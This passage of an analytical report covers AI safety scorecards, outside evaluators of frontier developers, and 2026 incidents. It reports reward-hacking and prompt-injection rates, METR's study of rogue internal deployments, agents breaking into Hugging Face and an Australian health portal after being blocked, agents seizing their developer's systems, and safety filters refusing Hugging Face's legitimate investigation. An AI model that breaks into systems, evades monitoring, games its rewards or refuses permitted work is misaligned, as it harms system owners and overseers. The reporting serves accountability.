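(3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 0) ÷ 6 = 2.50

OpenAI also averaged 2.50, but that doesn't mean it and Anthropic were equally prepared. OpenAI scored 3 on containment and averaged 2.4 on the other five practices. Anthropic averaged 3 on those five, but GuideLight gave it zero on containment because it hadn't said what it would do if they failed.

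Counting containment twice breaks the tie. Anthropic's average falls to 15 ÷ 7, or 2.14, and OpenAI's rises to 18 ÷ 7, or 2.57. Under a minimum-score rule, which gives each company its lowest mark, Anthropic would drop to zero. OpenAI would rank above it unless OpenAI also scored zero on another practice. Meta, which shared last place on containment, would presumably fall to the bottom with Anthropic.

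Whether to average a developer's marks or use the lowest one depends on whether one practice can make up for another. The case for using the lowest is fairly strong here. Staff may learn from monitoring that a model is evading control, but that's much less useful if they haven't settled who can shut the model down. But a zero from GuideLight means it found no public plan, so using the lowest mark is most severe where there is the least evidence. In the AI Safety Index, it would give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ and Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies would fail. Printing all the marks next to the average avoids the problem and takes almost no extra work.

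### Why the rankings differ

Five companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and the framework study.

| Company | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, frameworks only | Framework study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |

Both scorecards rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last of the five. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because SaferAI supplied the indicators for the index's frameworks domain and shared its underlying evidence, although the institute's reviewers gave the grades. The scorecards also covered different versions of Anthropic's framework. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2, from before the company dropped its unilateral pause, while the institute's reviewers marked Anthropic down for that change and still put it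 first.

Meta and Google DeepMind swap places because broader scorecards also count research and system cards, where Google DeepMind is much stronger. Meta's framework sets out concrete threat scenarios and covers monitoring after release more fully, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, a broader scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. On frameworks alone, the two companies are close in the index as well.

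GuideLight's containment grades rank companies in a different order than usual because they cover one narrow practice. A company can lead a broad scorecard and still come last on a very important question, and readers can't tell this from the broad grade.

### Grading disclosure or grading safety

The main criticism of all these scorecards is that they measure disclosure better than conduct. The same criticism applied to the study of the White House pledges. The Future of Life Institute largely concedes this about its own scorecard, and adds that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

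The companies all criticized GuideLight's grades for being based on public documents, some more convincingly than others. OpenAI said it had a process for restricting a model's permissions, pausing work or taking the model offline, and had used it. Google said the grades didn't reflect all its safety measures but, as Inc. Russia reports, did not answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one and pointed to its existing system for assessing risk. A company could confirm that it has a plan without helping an attacker, so refusing to do so weakens its criticism.

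Legal risk is a better excuse for vagueness. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer quoted by Inc. Russia, says that a company that publishes very specific commitments and then breaks them may face false advertising claims. Stelling and colleagues reject this kind of concern because they see exposure to liability as part of the accountability that frameworks should provide. They chose criteria that they think companies ought to document in public, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management.

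Scorecards can also overrate developers. xAI promised in its framework to share test results and then released its Grok 4 model without a system card. On a scorecard based only on frameworks, xAI would still get credit for the promise.

The criticism applies to some parts of the AI Safety Index more than others. The information-sharing domain grades disclosure by design. The current-harms domain uses benchmark results from outside groups and a record of reported incidents, neither of which companies can easily improve by writing a better policy. In that domain, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got a C- and Meta a D-, although Meta is well ahead of both overall. Meta's overall lead therefore comes at least partly from its policies, testing programme and disclosures. Benchmarks have their own limits, and one reviewer called the current-harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

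Chinese companies have a particular reason to object to these scorecards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledges that it graded practices such as self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that companies in China already faced binding rules. The 2026 edition gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain, which helps but doesn't settle how to grade missing information. On governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at those companies.

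One outside check suggests that the top rankings reflect more than good documentation. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI attacked the safeguards of four models, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's held while Google's and xAI's were each broken for under $300. This is limited evidence because it covers only four models and one kind of danger, but it is consistent with the high rankings of Anthropic and OpenAI and the low ranking of xAI, though not with Google DeepMind's position close behind the leaders.

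### The scorers' own interests

Scorecard makers generally want something from the companies they grade. The Future of Life Institute aims to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI, and two of the 37 indicators in its scorecard are hard to defend as measures of safety. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and a careful company might refuse to endorse such a ban.

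If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators evenly, full marks for answering the survey would add only about 0.07 points to the overall score. But that would have raised xAI from 0.65 to 0.72, and from an F to a D-.

The Future of Life Institute says it chose its panelists for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Several are distinguished academics, and some are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which advocates AI regulation. David Krueger founded Evitable and, on the institute's summary page, called companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". Strong opinions don't make the panelists' grades wrong, but they are a good reason to publish each panelist's grades separately.

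SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest, because it helped write G42's framework and then ranked it third of twelve, above those of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in their footnotes, and a sceptic can re-mark G42 using the quotations in their published reasons. GuideLight grades companies against a standard that it wrote and wants them to adopt.

### Whether companies changed anything

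Meta looks like the best example of a company responding to its grades, but other factors could explain its improvement equally well. It got an F in the first AI Safety Index, from 2024, which Tom's Guide covered in *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and has since risen to a D+. It moved from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, helped by a more detailed framework. The two grades aren't strictly comparable, because the first index used 42 indicators and covered only six companies. Meta and four other developers also published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, and Meta had changed its AI leadership.

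Whistleblowing policies show how hard it is to credit scorecards for new disclosures. In mid-2025 only OpenAI had published its full policy, and the Future of Life Institute noted that it did so after the press exposed restrictive clauses in its staff agreements. Anthropic had also published its full policy by 2026. The institute had asked about these policies for its index, but the press reports on OpenAI came earlier.

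xAI skipped the survey for the first time since the first edition and fell from fourth place to seventh. No company has scored above a C+ in either of the last two editions.

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators, but their own study provides little evidence of this. Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks during the scoring, and both lost marks on several criteria because they promised less in the new versions.

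## Tests and reviews by outside evaluators

Outside evaluators gather their own evidence, while scorekeepers work from what developers have written. Anyone with an account can test a released model. But evaluators need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, read the logs of agents working inside the company or question an engineer, and the developer usually sets conditions on what they may publish.

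### Testing released models without permission

In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares how leading models behave when they act as agents. Its 17 benchmarks cover hazards such as ideological bias and "dark patterns" (ways of manipulating users), according to iAfrica.

Gray Swan ran a benchmark that measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each did it 4.1% of the time. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan presumably ran each scenario many times, since one failure in 25 runs would be 4%. Repetition makes the rates more precise, but 25 scenarios are still a small sample of the ways a model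 could cheat. A different set of scenarios might erase the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%, but very probably not the gap between 4% and 50%.

Google's models did much better on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers given 15 tries succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

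The limit of 15 tries matters a great deal. If every try had the same independent chance of success, Argon's 2.3% would rise to about 14% for an attacker who tried 100 times:

1 − (1 − 0.023)^(100/15) ≈ 0.14

Real attackers can keep trying, and they learn from their failures. iAfrica reports that the models' safeguards against misuse in chemistry and biology also became less effective against repeated attempts.

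Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also sells services to the companies it scores. When it raised $40 million, it advertised itself as trusted by every major frontier lab. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* counts 11 recent system cards that name it as an evaluator, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*, and OpenAI's model came first for reward hacking. However, an Nvidia model came last for prompt injection, even though Nvidia is developing 12 benchmarks with Gray Swan.

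There is no sign here that Gray Swan distorted its results. The best protection against such distortion is for other people to test the same models, as FAR.AI already does for misuse safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the aim as a measure "anyone can check". Readers lose this protection when a test depends on private access. However, public testers can't examine a model before customers have it, or one that the developer keeps for its own use.

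### Testing models before release

The developer decides who tests a model before release. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared outside testing arrangements for eight companies' models, relying partly on the companies' survey responses. It found no mention of outside testing for the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The arrangements for the other five companies' models differed considerably.

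| Company and model | Outside testers | Longest continuous access | Publication of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Not stated | By testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named, including METR, Apollo Research and two government institutes | Two to three weeks | By testers, with OpenAI's prior approval |
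| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Three to five weeks | Company staff graded the harms and wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | More than five weeks | By testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | An academy under China's industry ministry | Not stated | By testers, without approval once the model is out |

xAI's testers had the longest access on this list, but the claim comes from xAI, and since it named no testers, nobody can ask them about it. Two or three weeks isn't long for a model that may have taken months to train. The depth of access matters too. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai say they provided a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, however harmful. Testers use it to find out what the model could do for someone who had got around its safeguards. Google DeepMind switched off its safety filters but left the model's training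 as it was.

OpenAI has published more than most developers about its terms for outside testers. It explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that testers sign confidentiality agreements and that it reviews and approves what they publish, both to check accuracy and to protect confidential information. It offers to pay all testers, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results. The hope of being invited back may still influence evaluators.

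The contract excerpts that OpenAI attached are stricter than the description. They treat the outputs of any model unreleased at the time of publication as confidential, along with anything the tester discovered by using it and the terms of the agreement itself. If a tester finds something alarming and OpenAI shelves the model, the finding stays confidential unless OpenAI agrees to release it, although the public might learn a good deal from a model too dangerous to sell. Testers can publish without approval once a model is released, provided they rerun their tests on the released version. OpenAI makes the final decision on what its system card includes about their work.

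Developers can show what they did with outside advice. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, it invited outsiders to criticise its method for estimating how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to do harm. It then listed the recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others.

Responses like that appear to be rare. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings. They classed 211 findings as bad news about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard by the developers' own frameworks. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, the company had published no specific and proportionate response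 that it credited to the finding. Casper and colleagues traced some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is best read as an upper limit on how often companies ignored a serious finding, because it counts a company as not having responded if it fixed a fault without saying why or told only the evaluator. Casper has also co-written proposals for deeper access, so he has a position in this debate. Still, crediting an outsider for finding a fault that is already fixed takes a company very little effort. For five findings in six, nobody outside the company can tell whether the evaluation changed anything.

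### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined companies rather than single models about to go on sale. It assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

Between 16 February and 16 March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, which are the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. Each also gave METR private information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR combined this with its own tests and public documents. It also used a survey of 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI at work, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

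METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

METR published the report through a new process. It first wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report itself, and the companies had no right to approve it. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response. This gave METR more independence than earlier agreements, which had required it to submit certain reports for approval.

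In the redaction statement at the top, METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgment it admits was subjective. Companies also removed a number of interesting supporting details that METR didn't mark. A statement that notes no removals therefore means METR thinks its conclusions stand without the missing material, but it doesn't show how much is missing.

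METR also chose to leave out some unflattering claims that it could neither firmly defend nor connect closely to its main question, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. As a result, readers learn that the danger exists in the industry, but not which of the four companies has the most to fix. A scorecard shows which company is furthest behind, but it is based on much less information about what happens inside the companies.

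### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

The reviewers haven't always agreed with the company. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) also updated the review to match the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, which suggests that the criticism had some effect.

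Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August. It raised the estimated risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In METR's 20 October review of that claim, Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to pose a higher risk. They attributed the low risk much less to Anthropic's safeguards or the way it trains its models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Zvi Mowshowitz summarized the review in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, saying that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

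METR's agreement with Anthropic may be short-lived. If weak capabilities are the main reason for calling the risk low, that reason gets weaker with each new model. Capabilities are also the part of the case that METR can best check for itself, by testing models. Anthropic holds most of the evidence on safeguards and training.

METR's reviewers read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever the reasons for the cuts, anyone relying on the public report alone would have thought too highly of the company's monitoring. METR couldn't publish the examples, but telling readers that they made the monitoring look weaker was almost as useful.

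METR's review of 5 November covered the automated-research section of the same August report. Its estimate of a twofold speed-up in AI development at Anthropic has a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times. What used to be a year's progress would take about nine months at the lower end and four months at the upper end. These are very different situations to prepare for, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that could help readers judge which is more likely.

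### Working inside the company

Much of the evidence METR needed for those reviews exists only on the developer's systems. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for embedded assessments, in which evaluators work on those systems, usually in the company's offices. The evaluators get access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk work, or of senior alignment researchers. Inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

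A developer can show more sensitive material to evaluators who work on site, because the material doesn't have to leave the building. The evaluators can also follow up on anything odd without negotiating for another set of documents. However, they take up staff time, may see secrets unrelated to their task, and may document findings that could create legal risk for the developer.

The first outside reviews were short. METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026, and in the summer it spent six days at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, looking into the break-in at Hugging Face. METR and Redwood each also sent a researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes strict terms. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site,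 and their OpenAI-issued devices stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not disclose any redactions on their own. OpenAI told them that it had fixed the faults affecting its live safeguards, but they had not checked.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. But in private negotiations both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry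 secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but there are few qualified evaluators, and one who has worked at only one company can't tell whether its practices are unusual.

#### METR at Anthropic

The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October are much closer to what Amodei had promised. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require only narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public, and much of the material it could redact, such as customer data, is already off limits to METR. UA.News reports that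 Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. In the lowest tier, an evaluator does a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing a chapter of the August risk report on those terms. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

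Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison reflects poorly on Anthropic, since big banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He would still rather have the arrangement than not, which seems right. Six people can establish that something is wrong in the areas they examine, but if they find nothing, that is little evidence about the areas they didn't reach.

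#### OpenAI's pilot

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". The pilot OpenAI announced on 16 November offers four organisations narrower access.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims are specific enough to be proved false, and Apollo will publish two reports on them. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can talk to, although Apollo may suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI is not allowed to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but it can limit the evidence Apollo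 publishes in support of a conclusion.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, such as from a document. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. This rule protects OpenAI from the publication of unverified rumors, and it means Apollo can use an employee's unconfirmed account only as a lead.

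METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader survey. A second METR study, on monitoring, does not yet have an agreed scope. Transluce, a research organisation, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

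In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He says none of the four partners will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. That is a serious gap, because compliance is the hardest part of the safety record for outsiders to see.

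Other critics focused on the evaluators' limited access to staff. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, said the company was quietly walking back Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to talk to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

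### How much assurance each review gives

"Independent review" can mean anything from two weeks of testing a chatbot to months of work in the developer's office. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a review deserves. Staff of METR and Apollo are among the co-authors, so some of the likely auditors helped design the scale.

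At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of risk across the company.

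At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the top two levels, auditors would make even fewer assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. Only AAL-4 would let them rule out deception by the company about anything important. Neither level is yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

Brundage and colleagues haven't graded the reviews described here. The placements below are estimates from their definitions and the published terms.

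| Review | What the evaluators had to go on | Probable level |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker | Released models | Below AAL-1, which assumes non-public access |
| Tests before release | Early models, for a few weeks | AAL-1 at most |
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic | The internal version of the company's risk report | AAL-1 |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Internal models and private information from four companies | AAL-1, with some of the breadth of AAL-2 |
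| METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic | 11 weeks at the company | Near AAL-2, on one subject |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Internal records and approved staff, for four agreed claims | AAL-1, deeper on those claims |
| METR's employee-level access at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | AAL-2, if six people can cover enough |

The October review could arguably rank lower, since its writers called it fairly lightweight. Goodfire's work at OpenAI doesn't fit on the scale, because it mainly helps the company improve its models.

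An assurance level describes how certain auditors can be of their findings, not how much they disclose. In the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood had access to internal code and technical staff, but the public got only a broad summary. Brundage and colleagues accept summaries for outsiders, provided the board and executives get the full report. They also want every report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions change. METR's view that Anthropic's models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, for example, needs an expiry date.

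### Whether a guest can be independent

All the access described here is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking its pilot to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which leading developers agreed to independent assessments in September 2026. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that these developers still have considerable control over what evaluators examine and publish.

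A company's power to withdraw from a review may distort the public record more than its power to redact. In METR's four-company pilot, any participant could have withdrawn silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information. Suppose ten such reviews begin, three find serious problems, and the companies involved withdraw from two of those three. Readers would then see serious problems in one of eight reviews (12.5%) instead of three of ten (30%), even if every published review were honest. They also could not hold the withdrawals against the two companies, because they would not know that those companies had taken part.

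All four companies stayed in METR's pilot, and the option to leave may have persuaded them to join. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with companies, and that this affected both the pilot's design and some smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It can therefore afford to lose a partner, but only developers can give it access to their logs.

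Commercial ties make the problem worse. Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, but Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Anthropic says it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

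Anthropic's tiers create a subtler incentive for new evaluators to soften their reports. Anthropic reserves the right to approve a new evaluator's reports while the two sides get to know each other, and it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. A new evaluator will naturally wonder whether a harsh first report would delay its move to a higher tier, even if Anthropic only wants to see that the evaluator can keep information confidential.

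The evidence so far is more encouraging than the incentives would suggest. METR told Anthropic in May that the company's argument didn't support its conclusion. In October, METR published harsh criticism under terms that would have let Anthropic block the whole review. Between May and October, Anthropic gave METR more access. But one evaluator's experience with one company doesn't prove much, especially because METR is the best-known evaluator in the field and dropping it would be embarrassing.

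Some fixes don't need a law. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose financial ties, observe cooling-off periods before moving between auditing and industry, and work on standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Charnock and colleagues want developers to explain any refusal to give an evaluator information it requests. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

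A fixed timetable would also make withdrawal easier to notice, because a quarterly report would be missing. Announcing a review when it begins would have the same effect. Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly named their embedded evaluators, so if METR's access at Anthropic ended next spring, people would ask why. METR tentatively plans to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026, and readers will now know which companies to expect.

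## How the AI agent break-ins of 2026 became public

In 2026, AI agents run by several developers got into outside systems without permission, often while the developers were testing the agents' hacking skills. Most of the cases with a known history came out because a developer went back through its own logs. The systems' owners seldom noticed the break-ins. An owner who does notice the traces of one can go public without asking the developer, whereas embedded evaluators see only what the developer has agreed to show them.

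### Who noticed and who told the public

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | Who told the public | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face within days; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | 5 days for the break-in, 10 for whose agents they were |
| An OpenAI agent at an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI | Australia's prime minister, 23 September | 97 days |
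| OpenAI's agents at a German-language wiki in Graz | Unclear | Unclear | In the press by 5 September | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents at RubyGems, a public library of software packages | Unclear | Unclear | In the press by 12 September | Unclear |
| Three cases involving Anthropic's Claude models | April at the earliest | Anthropic, by 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
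| A fourth Claude case | January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic, 9 September | About eight months |
| Claude in a test by the UK AI Security Institute | Unclear | The institute | The institute, 4 August | Unclear |
| Meta's and Google's cases | Unclear | Unclear | The companies | Unclear |

*OpenAI-Agent knackt Australiens Medicare-Portal* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the Australian access and lists the wiki and RubyGems among earlier incidents. An OpenAI research team had asked an internal model to look up public spending on medicines, and the agent got into the portal after the portal had repeatedly blocked its requests. Australian government systems did not detect the access. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters about it 13 days later. According to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked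 Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*, he said three other government websites might also be affected. OpenAI said its review had found access to aggregate statistics and internal file names but not to patient records.

The 84 days include the time before OpenAI found the access and any time it then spent deciding whom to tell. Only the second part is a failure of candour. The two parts are easy to separate in Anthropic's first three cases, because the earliest went unnoticed for about three months and Anthropic published six days after it had identified all three. Better monitoring could have made those cases public months sooner, while faster publication would have made little difference. But slow detection doesn't explain every delay, since Outlook India also reports that OpenAI at first chose not to disclose some incidents.

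OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to start its review on 23 July. Anthropic found transcripts suggesting unauthorised internet access that same day. The fourth case turned up in August, while staff were gathering transcripts for METR to examine. Until then, nobody had searched those records for this kind of event.

Some of the dates depend on what counts as the start of an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* dates the start of the Hugging Face incident to 9 July. OpenAI's own report says the agents reached the internet on 8 July, and traces the behaviour leading up to that back to May. The table counts from 11 July, when the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems. For Meta and Google, Outlook India says only that they disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed outside systems.

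### The first accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other companies and researchers use. On 16 July 2026, it said in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

The victim did not know whose model was responsible. It suggested that someone might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model, and it assumed that an attacker had chosen the target. That assumption was reasonable but wrong. A victim can often establish what happened on its own machines, but it can't see what instructions an agent received or why it broke in.

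Hugging Face struggled to analyse even the part it could see. The company first gave its log of more than 17,000 events to commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then analysed the log with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own computers.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's own agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, but neither company could make much sense of its evidence without the other's.

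OpenAI went public the next day. Its statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" and attributed it to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. It also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the models' anomalous activity. That was true, but it made OpenAI's detection sound better than it was, because the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and concerned a separate intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems.

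The Record noted that OpenAI had not said what data the agents had accessed or how long they had gone undetected. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the company still had not explained how the models worked together or which internal controls might have failed. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, posted a list of 13 things to investigate. By the end of the month, he was one of the outside investigators working at OpenAI.

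OpenAI revised its account several times. Fortune noted that by 29 July OpenAI was calling the "pre-release model" "an internal-only prototype" that it had never meant to sell. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, sees nothing wrong with such corrections, provided the company dates them so that readers can tell what it knew and when. That seems right, because early accounts of an incident this complicated will contain mistakes, and a company that fears being caught in one will publish late.

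OpenAI said in a late-July update that it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents, and Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI saw the break-in as an isolated event. A month later, OpenAI reported that agents running on another internal model had seized control of some of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The Australian access had happened in June. Both incidents predated the update, though OpenAI may not have known about either when it wrote it. The investigation was only in its second week, so the lack of evidence mostly reflected how much the company had checked by then.

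### What OpenAI's technical report added

OpenAI had promised a technical report within weeks, and published a 37-page report on 26 August (OpenAI, 2026). Its most valuable part is a history of missed warnings that no victim or journalist could have written.

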